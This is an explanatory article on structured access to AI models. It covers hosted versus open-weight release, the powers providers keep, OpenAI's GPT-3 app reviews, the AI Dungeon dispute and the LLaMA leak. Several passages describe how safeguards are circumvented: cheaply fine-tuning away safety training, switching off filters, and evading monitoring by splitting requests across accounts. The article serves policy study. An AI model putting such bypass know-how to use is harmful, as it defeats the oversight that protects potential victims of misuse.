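# Structured access to AI models: keeping the weights private to identify, refuse and sanction misuse

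## What structured access is and what it lets a provider do

Structured access is a way of releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which the developer keeps the model and people use it through a channel the developer controls. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, introduced the idea under that name. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) contrasts it with the common practice of publishing a model for anyone to download, which leaves the developer little control over what happens to it. Developers who keep the model and run it for users remotely can notice misuse, refuse requests, change the model, revoke access and pursue users who broke the rules.

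The developer keeps a file containing the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does useful things. Anyone with the file and strong enough computers can run the model, copy it, or alter it by training it further, which engineers call fine-tuning. If anyone can download the weights for free, the model is called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights after their release.

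A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on servers it controls and lets other people send it requests. Such a model is called a hosted model, and the company is its provider. People use a hosted model through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. A bank that wants a model inside its customer service page would use the API.

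### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Providers run different checks in different orders, but a well-guarded service works roughly like this.

The provider's servers first identify the account making the request. A person logs in, while software presents a secret key that belongs to an account. The servers then apply a rate limit, which caps how much the account may use in a given time. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a common design called the token bucket, in which each user has an allowance that shrinks with use and refills on a schedule.

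The request's text then goes through an input check, often a classifier, which is a separate model that only labels text as allowed or harmful. If the check flags the request, the provider can block it. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which may still refuse, because developers train their models to refuse certain kinds of request. If the main model does write the emails, another check can catch them before they reach the customer.

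The provider's systems also log the exchange. Software or staff later search the logs for patterns that can't be seen in a single message, such as one account asking for forty versions of the same email, each aimed at a different employee of one firm. The provider can then tighten the account's limits, suspend it or ban it.

If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, no provider stands between them and the model, so there is no login, rate limit, log, later review or action on the account. The input and output checks may come with the download, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Only the model's tendency to refuse remains, because it is in the weights.

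Safety training is fairly easy to remove once a model's weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it the only mitigation that still applies after release, and add that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Their view carries some weight because the safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Today's largest models cost far more to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect this risk to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But one such actor can remove a model's safety training and upload the modified model for others to use.

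Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, and researchers have used this to remove safeguards from models including OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Toh and Jain, the difference from open weights is that the provider can detect and stop such an attempt. Many people also use open-weight models without downloading them, through hosting companies that have their own logins and logs. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to move to those companies. A host can ban a customer from its servers, but the customer can still download the weights.

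### Shevlane's argument

Shevlane's main example of structured access is laboratories that print DNA sequences to order. The product serves legitimate research, but in theory a customer could use it to make a biological weapon, so the laboratory has to screen each order. The customer receives the DNA but has no access to the machine that made it. As the machines become more widely available, some people want manufacturers to build in locks that limit what a machine can print. This is harder than screening orders because the machine is on someone else's premises, and the same difficulty applies to AI models that run on users' own computers.

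Shevlane argued that AI resembles DNA printing more than something like a scientific paper because software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on a file of weights, and on the right computer they can also use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by topic. Publishing the file gives people both the information and the tool. Structured access lets them use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it.

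Structured access requires two kinds of controls. Use controls limit who may use the system, for what and how. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to offer diagnoses, which is a procedural control. Vetting has the advantage that medical students can still ask about anatomy.

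Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. The most obvious is keeping the weights secret. Others are good computer security and quotas that make it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers. Shevlane's central claim is that use controls achieve little without these protections. Users who can retrain the model can remove any safeguards the developer built into it, and users who can copy it can give it to people who were never vetted.

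Shevlane thought a developer could not get the same result as structured access by publishing most of a model and leaving out the dangerous part. He argued that selective disclosure suits facts, since a government can reveal one number and conceal another. But the same practical knowledge serves good and bad ends, so "there exists no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good ends alone.

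Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot from Microsoft researchers. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text. The model produced nothing without that code, but users could find a substitute online and then get any reply the model could generate, including offensive ones. Shevlane allowed that users who take the trouble to find the missing code may be more responsible on average, but he called this a very imprecise and insecure way to steer what people do.

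DialoGPT is an easy case for the "no sweet spot" argument because its missing piece was so simple to replace. Later research has found a kind of withholding that holds up better, in which the developer filters hazardous material out of the training data so that the published model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering among the most durable defences available for open weights, because tampering cannot bring back what the model never knew. A user can still feed it the missing material from outside. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological risks, but that one attempt on an OpenAI open-weight model proved ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, where the knowledge is nearly identical. Some fields therefore do have a sweet spot, and the argument against one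 is strongest where the harmful skill and the useful skill are the same.

Shevlane's other two objections to disclosure still hold. A developer cannot take back information after sharing it, and recipients can pass it on to people the developer would never have chosen. In a shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer who keeps the weights can withdraw the model or narrow what it does if it turns out to do serious harm.

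None of this strictly requires a cloud service, and Shevlane described ways to control models that run on users' own hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, make the model so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins it, or issue licences that expire. Some products have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on an internet connection. But he thought local control would be hard to maintain, because the developer cannot watch what users do and a determined attacker has the file and as much time as they need to break its protections.

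A developer that hosts its model can also use rules that software could not apply on its own. OpenAI, for example, listed which uses of its language model GPT-3 were allowed, which were forbidden and which it would judge case by case. A provider can revise such a list at any time. It can also offer different capabilities to different kinds of user, which is called tiered access, and permit some modification, for instance by fine-tuning the model for a customer after vetting the proposal.

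Shevlane made a case for what structured access could make possible, but his chapter doesn't measure how often providers catch misuse. He also acknowledged that hosting is expensive, perhaps too expensive for a university laboratory, and proposed a shared platform that would host models from many developers and set common standards for access. Another drawback is that monitoring raises privacy questions. Structured access also gives a good deal of power to whoever runs the servers, so he proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules.

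### Solaiman's gradient

There are more ways to release a model than Shevlane's division between keeping the weights private and publishing them suggests. Irene Solaiman, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, looked at how developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their practices in six levels.

The most restrictive option is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use and whose existence may be secret. DeepMind's language model Gopher was a publicly known example. The next option is gradual or staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks. Hosted access lets people use a model through an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney. Cloud or API access also lets them build products on the model or, sometimes, fine-tune it. With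 a downloadable model, users get the weights. A fully open system adds everything else, including the training data and code. BLOOM, built by more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience community, is an example.

Developers can make hosted, API and downloadable systems public, or gate them by selecting who gets access. Gating works better when the model stays on a server, because the developer can later withdraw anyone's access. Once the developer sends out the weights, any recipient can forward the file, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman still saw some value in gated downloads because they make sharing harder.

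In her account, more open release makes auditing and outside research easier but risk harder to control, while more closed release concentrates power in a few well-funded companies, which then decide what the technology does and whose values it reflects. She did not recommend one level of openness for every system. Her figures show that powerful language models from large companies tended to be more closed after 2019. She noted that this could reflect caution about risk as well as the number of large companies able to build such models and keep them closed.

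Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes movement between levels. Shevlane did not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because each stage was a download and OpenAI had no control over a model size once it was out. A developer does keep control during a stage that runs on its own servers. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai presented its model GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening first. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through the API, and the weights followed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade report, dates the publication of the weights to 28 August, so Z.ai had a provider's full set of powers over the model for two weeks before permanently giving up most of them.

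The gradient records what a developer makes available. Two years later, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that it does not show whether people can use what is available. They divide access into three parts: resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (the skill it takes) and utility (whether the system does what the user wants, for example in the user's language). They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, at a cost of $200,000 or more before servers. Users needed only an account for GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept private.

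A closed model with an easy-to-use chat interface may reach more people, including malicious ones, than an open model that needs expensive hardware. Cost keeps some abusers away from large open-weight models, but it equally keeps away university departments, and it stops being a barrier when someone makes a smaller version. Easy access also gives the provider more work in managing misuse. Solaiman and colleagues say this work involves deciding what counts as misuse, detecting it, intervening, limiting the system's reach, and paying for all of this as the number of users grows. Controlling the servers gives a provider the opportunity to do these things but doesn't ensure that they get done.

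A provider can also offer one model at several levels of access at once. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call the whole set of arrangements an access regime. They imagine a company that gives the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model through the API, and offers the public a chat window.

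### The five powers

Toh and Jain list seven things a developer can still do after release if it hosts the model: monitor use, limit use, spot unusual behaviour, investigate abuse, cut users off, improve the safeguards and retire the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. Several of the seven overlap, and the list includes no punishments. A provider's powers can be grouped more simply into five.

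With structured access, a provider can identify misuse by noticing it and tracing it to an account. It can refuse a particular request, either because a classifier blocks it or because the model itself declines. It can revise the model or its safeguards after release, for all users at once. It can revoke access for one user, a group or everybody. It can also sanction misusers, which means making them face a consequence for past misuse beyond losing access, such as a lawsuit or a report to the police.

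The table follows these powers along Solaiman's six levels.

| Level | Identify | Refuse | Revise | Revoke | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Yes, but the only users are insiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an employer |
| Gradual or staged | Only for stages on the developer's servers | Fully until the weights go out | Fully until the weights go out | Only for stages on the developer's servers | Strongest while users need accounts |
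| Hosted | Yes, with accounts and logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the account leads to a real person |
| Cloud or API | Yes, though a customer's product can hide the end user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, most easily against the customer who holds the account |
| Downloadable | No, apart from indirect signs | Only through training that users can undo | Only in new versions; old copies stay as they are | No; the developer can only stop offering the file | Only through a licence or the law, if someone finds the user |
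| Fully open | No, apart from indirect signs | Only through training that users can undo or leave out of a rebuilt model | Only in new versions; old copies stay as they are | No, and gating is impossible by definition | Only through a licence or the law, if someone finds the user |

A developer loses the most control when it goes from offering API access to letting people download the model. After that, it has only a few limited options. It can hide identifying marks in the model so that altered copies can be traced back to it, and it can examine the altered versions that people post publicly, though Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques still leave it seeing less than it would through an API. It can also publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing,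 and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing those copies. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but a developer can't enforce them until it learns of a breach.

A "yes" above the break in the table means that the provider could take that action. Whether it can in a given case depends on four further conditions.

To identify misuse, a provider needs a log, or at least some monitoring as requests come in. Any sanction that needs evidence also depends on these records. Some business contracts provide for zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep the customer's requests and the model's answers. Under such a contract, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider cannot later review weeks of requests to find a pattern.

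Providers most need to know who a user is when they revoke access or impose sanctions. Banning an account is easy, but it has little effect if the user can freely open another. People also share passwords and screens, as Solaiman observed, and thieves steal API keys, so the account holder may not be the person using the model. When a reseller buys access and passes it on, the provider may see only the reseller. To sue a user, the provider needs a name and an address in a country whose courts will act, as well as a stable account.

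Before a provider can refuse a request or fairly ban a user, someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and that decision is rarely technical. The safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion mainly blocked sexual content and let violence and gore through, which Solaiman read as a moral judgement about both. Filters on sensitive topics can also block whole groups of people from discussing themselves. Revising a model also requires someone to decide which of its behaviours count as faults.

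The remaining condition for all five powers is that the provider is willing to use them. Refusals and false alarms annoy paying customers, and changes to a model can break products that other companies have built on it. Kembery and Reed warn that companies may favor an access regime that brings in more revenue even if it also helps malicious actors. They want developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or revoke access. Writing down a rule before knowing which customer it will affect makes it at least a little harder for a provider to avoid enforcing it.

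Even a willing provider with good logs governs only its own model. Tse and colleagues apply a test of marginal risk to open releases: a model adds little danger if it only offers what is already easy to get elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to refusals, which protect little if an equally capable model is free to download. By Z.ai's own figures, reproduced by KIberblick, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. It remained behind both at turning a flaw into a working attack. At the end of August 2026, a ban from Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have hindered an attacker only a little in finding flaws, but considerably more in exploiting them.

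## Reviewing every application: OpenAI's GPT-3 interface

Before OpenAI hosted its language models, it tried to limit misuse by choosing how large a model to publish. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model and publishing a much smaller one because it worried about malicious uses.

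That first version had 124 million parameters, roughly the number of weights in the model. OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI did not change its position to a "staged release" until May.

OpenAI and its research partners studied GPT-2 between release stages. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of ten, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of real misuse, but it had no logs of what people did with their downloaded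 copies, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

As with DialoGPT, Shevlane counts this as selective disclosure rather than structured access. Users could alter the versions they had, as the Middlebury experiment showed. Limiting size also separates good uses from bad ones only crudely, because a smaller model that writes less convincing fake news is worse at other tasks too. OpenAI could not keep the larger versions out of reach for long either. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

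### Getting an application approved

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API and kept the weights private. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily by narrowing access if a harmful application turned up.

At first only approved customers could use the API, and developers with access still needed permission to launch a product. OpenAI's reviewers asked what the application did, how risky it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI divided uses into three classes, which Shevlane illustrates with extracting keywords from a passage (generally safe), spam (prohibited) and writing social media posts (judged case by case).

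The review depended heavily on how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if anyone could type any prompt and get large amounts of text back. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the length of the output, filtering it or having a person check it.

An early version of OpenAI's review form required developers to submit a video of each feature, up to two minutes long, in which they tried at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. They also had to state the maximum length of inputs and outputs and describe any safeguards, such as rate limits or human review. OpenAI said it would typically respond within two business days with an approval, a refusal or more questions. It also gave customers usage quotas, which limit how much text a spammer can produce before anyone notices.

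Shevlane's example of a constrained application is a chatbot that only answers questions about mathematics. OpenAI did not want developers to build chatbots that would discuss any topic, but its documentation suggested that this one would probably be acceptable. A developer could build it without retraining GPT-3 by writing a template with a few sample questions and answers, in which the mathematical questions get correct answers and a question about the 1996 US presidential election gets a polite refusal. The application would add each user question to the end of the template and send the whole text to GPT-3. The model tends to continue a pattern, so it should answer a question about triangles and decline one about politics.

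Every request carries the template along with the user's question, so OpenAI could compare what arrived at its servers with what the developer had promised. If the developer deleted the sample refusal and added examples of general conversation, the change would be visible in every later request. If the template stayed the same but the chatbot started answering questions about politics, OpenAI could see from the logs that the restriction didn't work, even though the developer had kept to the plan. OpenAI's terms covered both situations, because it could cut off an application for having too few safeguards as well as for causing harm. Shevlane says only that the provider could "in theory" notice such drift, and a person or some software would still have to make the comparison.

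### The AI Dungeon dispute

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, was close to the opposite of the mathematics chatbot. Players typed whatever they wanted their character to do, and a language model wrote what happened next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 with GPT-2 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

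OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players of Latitude's AI Dungeon were getting the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude switched on a new filter without telling players first. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* gives the date as 26 April.

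The filter worked badly, and players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Many were angrier that Latitude's staff would read flagged stories, which players had regarded as private. A security flaw that had recently exposed every story in the game added to their anger. One player who found the flaw downloaded several hundred thousand stories, analysed 188,000 of them, and found that 31 percent contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. That figure covers all sexual content, most of which Latitude allowed, so it doesn't measure how common the prohibited stories were.

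Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs on who noticed the problem first. Latitude says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly true, since Latitude could have found published stories while OpenAI's system also detected private ones. The monitoring seems slow in either case. Wired reports that players had been posting about the game writing children into sexual scenes since its first months, and the game had been running on GPT-3 for about nine months when OpenAI raised the issue.

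OpenAI had a lot of influence over Latitude because it was Latitude's only supplier of language models. Latitude says it had to either use OpenAI's filters, which it considered too strict for an adventure game, or build its own in a very short time. It believed there was a real risk that OpenAI would shut it down. A provider can therefore change how an application treats its users without dealing with those users directly, but the developer may rush the changes.

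Latitude banned some players automatically. Some of those bans were mistakes, and others punished players for text the model had written. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. After they told Latitude, it removed the material and trained a new model, which still produced unsafe text. Latitude attributed this to unsafe data in OpenAI's underlying model. A reviewer can see from a log that a prohibited story appeared in someone's account, but working out whether the user steered it there takes more care when the user and the model write alternate paragraphs. Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021 and later changed its main AI provider.

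### What OpenAI found in two years of use

OpenAI's research on misuse before and after GPT-2 had concentrated on influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material while hiding its role. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. The company had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

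As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output, because past influence campaigns had used long misleading articles written by hand. It then ran a pilot study with longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can amplify misleading content or make it look popular.

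The report is useful evidence that hosting a model lets a provider learn about misuse, but it is weak evidence of how much misuse there was. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the hundreds of cases or estimate how many it missed. The mix of cases it found also depends on which kinds are easy to detect. Racist roleplay is recognisable from the text alone, while a competent influence operation would try to look like ordinary marketing. In the same report, OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing, and its later work on covert operators found influence campaigns.

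OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI phased out its case-by-case approvals. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words, so it would have taken about 37,500 people to read one day's output. Reviewing 300 applications was feasible by comparison, but OpenAI could learn from it only what developers intended to build, and needed software to see what their users were doing.

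In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for its GPT-3 interface, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting straight away. It credited better safeguards for the change, including a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before launch, and it banned some categories of content entirely, such as adult material, because its systems couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

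OpenAI ended the wait before launch in October 2022. A developer could submit a shorter form and launch at once, provided the application followed the rules and sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. These identifiers help with a problem like AI Dungeon's because they let the provider tell whether prohibited requests come from one person or many. Developers had mixed feelings about the change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person recalled long delays under the old system, and another worried about spending months on a product and then learning that they had misunderstood the rules.

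OpenAI dropped the review altogether in March 2023. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI attributed the change to improvements in its automated monitoring. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson added that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of applications anyway. From then on, OpenAI would monitor each application's traffic and investigate if something looked wrong. TechCrunch noted that the change also let OpenAI take on more customers while it was under pressure to make a profit.

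The reviews may have been useful despite the high approval rate, since some people may never have applied because they expected a refusal, and others may have added safeguards in order to pass. But reviewers could judge only what applicants chose to tell them, and a spammer could describe a harmless product. Monitoring examines actual behaviour, but it begins only once an application is in use, and it depends on records. On the day it ended the reviews, OpenAI began limiting how long it kept API customers' data to 30 days by default, which made patterns that develop over months harder to spot.

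### When the text doesn't reveal the purpose

One reader objected to monitoring early on, in an online discussion of Shevlane's post on sharing powerful models. The reader said that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour, and that it may be unclear whether someone is using a model for a prohibited purpose, especially since misusers have a reason to hide it. The reply from Shevlane's side was that software can do the monitoring and should get better at it as AI improves, but that misuse might stay hidden because a user's queries and the model's answers won't always give enough information.

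OpenAI's experience supports both halves of that reply. Automated monitoring replaced most of the manual work, and it found the AI Dungeon stories, where the text itself broke the rules. Other rules depend on how the text is used. Shevlane mentions, for example, that OpenAI prohibited targeted political advertising. A request for three friendly sentences about a candidate's housing policy could come from a student or from a campaign that plans to send different versions to different voters. Better software can't tell which from a single request. It would need other clues, such as hundreds of similar requests from the same account, and a careful user could spread those over several accounts.

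A provider can ban the whole category, as OpenAI did with adult content, and accept that it will turn away legitimate users. Or it can ask users about their purpose in advance. The old reviews did this, which gave OpenAI a description to compare with later traffic, as in the mathematics example. The 2023 system did not require such a description.

In 2026, a developer who wants to use an ordinary model generally opens an account, accepts the provider's rules and starts sending requests, which the provider monitors automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the riskiest capabilities of their strongest models for vetted users. OpenAI also still individually approves the plugins that other companies offer inside ChatGPT, and its *App submission guidelines* allow it to remove an approved plugin that later breaks the rules. Some developers have complained that these approvals are slow, according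 to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

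## When the weights get out: Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

OpenAI could press Latitude to change AI Dungeon because the game did not work without OpenAI's servers. Stability AI and Meta lost that kind of leverage over users of their models sooner than they intended. Each company first limited who could use a new model, but the weights leaked within two weeks.

Stability AI always planned to publish the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after a restricted stage. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the company began offering a hosted version. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, describes reports that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, used the leaked model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. The planned public release came on 22 August, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

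Even in the restricted stage, though, approved researchers could get the weights themselves. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI told researchers that Hugging Face would host the weights for them once they had access, so the company relied on every approved researcher to keep the file private. Z.ai avoided that risk in August 2026 by letting outside partners test GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights.

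The leak mainly left Stability AI with less time to study the model's social effects. Solaiman says that serious research of this kind generally takes several weeks and sometimes years, and the company had less than two weeks. The leak barely affected the company's ability to refuse requests. ActuIA notes that users could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and they could do the same with the official download.

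### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Its licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have the weights. Meta said these limits would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

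On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that it then spread through several AI communities. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no single company can take it down.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reports that Meta also said it would continue its open research practices.

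Meta tried to limit the spread. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, it asked GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to remove a repository that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other users had copied the repository, and Meta's agent claimed that most of the copies also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

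Eleven days later, a *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023) denied that the repository infringed Meta's rights. The objection was plausible. Copyright mainly protects what people create, and an automated process produces a model's weights, so it is debatable whether anyone holds a copyright in the weights Meta was trying to recover.

### What became of the five powers

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak and asked what the company had done to track how people were distributing and using LLaMA (US Senate, 2023). Meta had no logs of what anyone did with the model on a private machine. The senators' examples of its use came from journalists, who had found people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder, among other things. Meta could therefore no longer identify misuse unless users talked about what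 they were doing.

LLaMA refused few requests even before anyone modified it. The senators reported that when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT declined and LLaMA wrote it. They said LLaMA would also produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. Meta had offered the model to researchers partly so that they could study such faults. That was a reasonable purpose, but it meant the leaked model had almost no safeguards against use by scammers.

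Meta could not change or revoke the copies of LLaMA already in circulation, though anyone hosting a service based on the model could shut that service down. Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers and was becoming expensive to run. This did not affect the copies of LLaMA in circulation.

Meta's notice asked GitHub to take appropriate action against the account holder. That sanction could penalize someone for helping to distribute the model, but not someone who quietly downloads the torrent and uses it for fraud. Meta knew which researchers it had approved, but it could not tell from a leaked copy who had passed it on unless each researcher's file had been marked differently.

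In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, a category with no adversary, and blame human and technical errors along with weak protections. That fits Meta's part, but somebody deliberately uploaded the file to 4chan. The senators thought that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given how little stood in the way. They asked whether it had considered instead using an API or a sandbox, meaning a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. With either, a dishonest researcher could still have misused LLaMA but would have had no file to post.

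### What a licence can do

Meta has since released several generations of Llama to anyone who accepts its licence. The Llama 4 licence, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids using the model for spam, fake reviews or impersonating a person without consent. Under the Llama 3 terms, Meta can end the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model immediately, according to ConductAtlas' analysis, *Llama Community License Agreement*.

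Meta's written rules for LLaMA resemble OpenAI's for GPT-3, but Meta has no traffic to check for violations. It has to learn of a breach some other way and then persuade the user or a court to act.

AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta sent the Heretic Free Software Project a legal notice about modified versions of Llama, and that the project removed them from every repository it controlled. AI Productivity read the notice as a sign that Meta would enforce its restrictions instead of just publishing them. Meta could enforce them here because Heretic was easy to find, published its work openly and chose to comply. Anyone who had already downloaded one of the modified models would still have it.

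Meta's lawyers would struggle to identify someone who uses the model to send spam from a rented server, because the spammer publishes nothing else and the messages don't show which model wrote them. A military laboratory could keep using the model after receiving a termination notice if its country's courts wouldn't enforce Meta's license.

The restrictions therefore mostly constrain people who were inclined to obey them. Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes this part of its complaint and calls on the open-source community to object to Meta's use of the term "open source". One commenter below it says that open source should mean unrestricted use, and another complains that Llama 4's licence excludes Europeans from its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A careful European company would have to do without those models, but a fraudster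 there could ignore the licence and use them.

### The case for publishing weights

If open weights give up so much control, the benefits need to be large. There are good reasons to think they are.

Outsiders can examine a published model as closely as its developer can. Without the developer's permission, they can look for faults that it missed or did not want to discuss. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, became a standard object of study for researchers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3 percent of the total.

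Most of those researchers could not have built such a model themselves. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of the most computationally demanding notable models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, including 16 made by industrial laboratories alone and one made by academic institutions alone. Unless companies share their models in some form, most university researchers have to study models much smaller than those the public uses.

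People can also adapt open models for purposes that don't interest the original developer. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that companies may see no profit in working on neglected tropical diseases or languages with little written material. A provider can offer fine-tuning through an API, but it decides which modifications to allow and how long to support them. A small group that has the weights can work on a problem for years, even if the developer loses interest.

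Privacy is another strong argument for open weights. AI Dungeon's players were angry that company staff might read their stories, and a hospital with patient records has more serious reasons to worry. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the records never leave the building. A provider can promise not to keep the data, but the hospital still has to trust that promise. Meta has no logs of what people do with its model on their own computers, which keeps a patient's diagnosis private but also hides fraud, and there is no obvious way to protect the patient without also hiding the fraud.

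Finally, a user with the weights doesn't depend on one company. Latitude had to rush out a filter because OpenAI was its only supplier. Even the senators who criticised Meta accepted in their letter that centralised AI could hold back competition and entrench the big technology firms. Defenders of open models still considered the letter dangerous, as the title of VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* indicates. Zuckerberg did not comment on the letter but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science.

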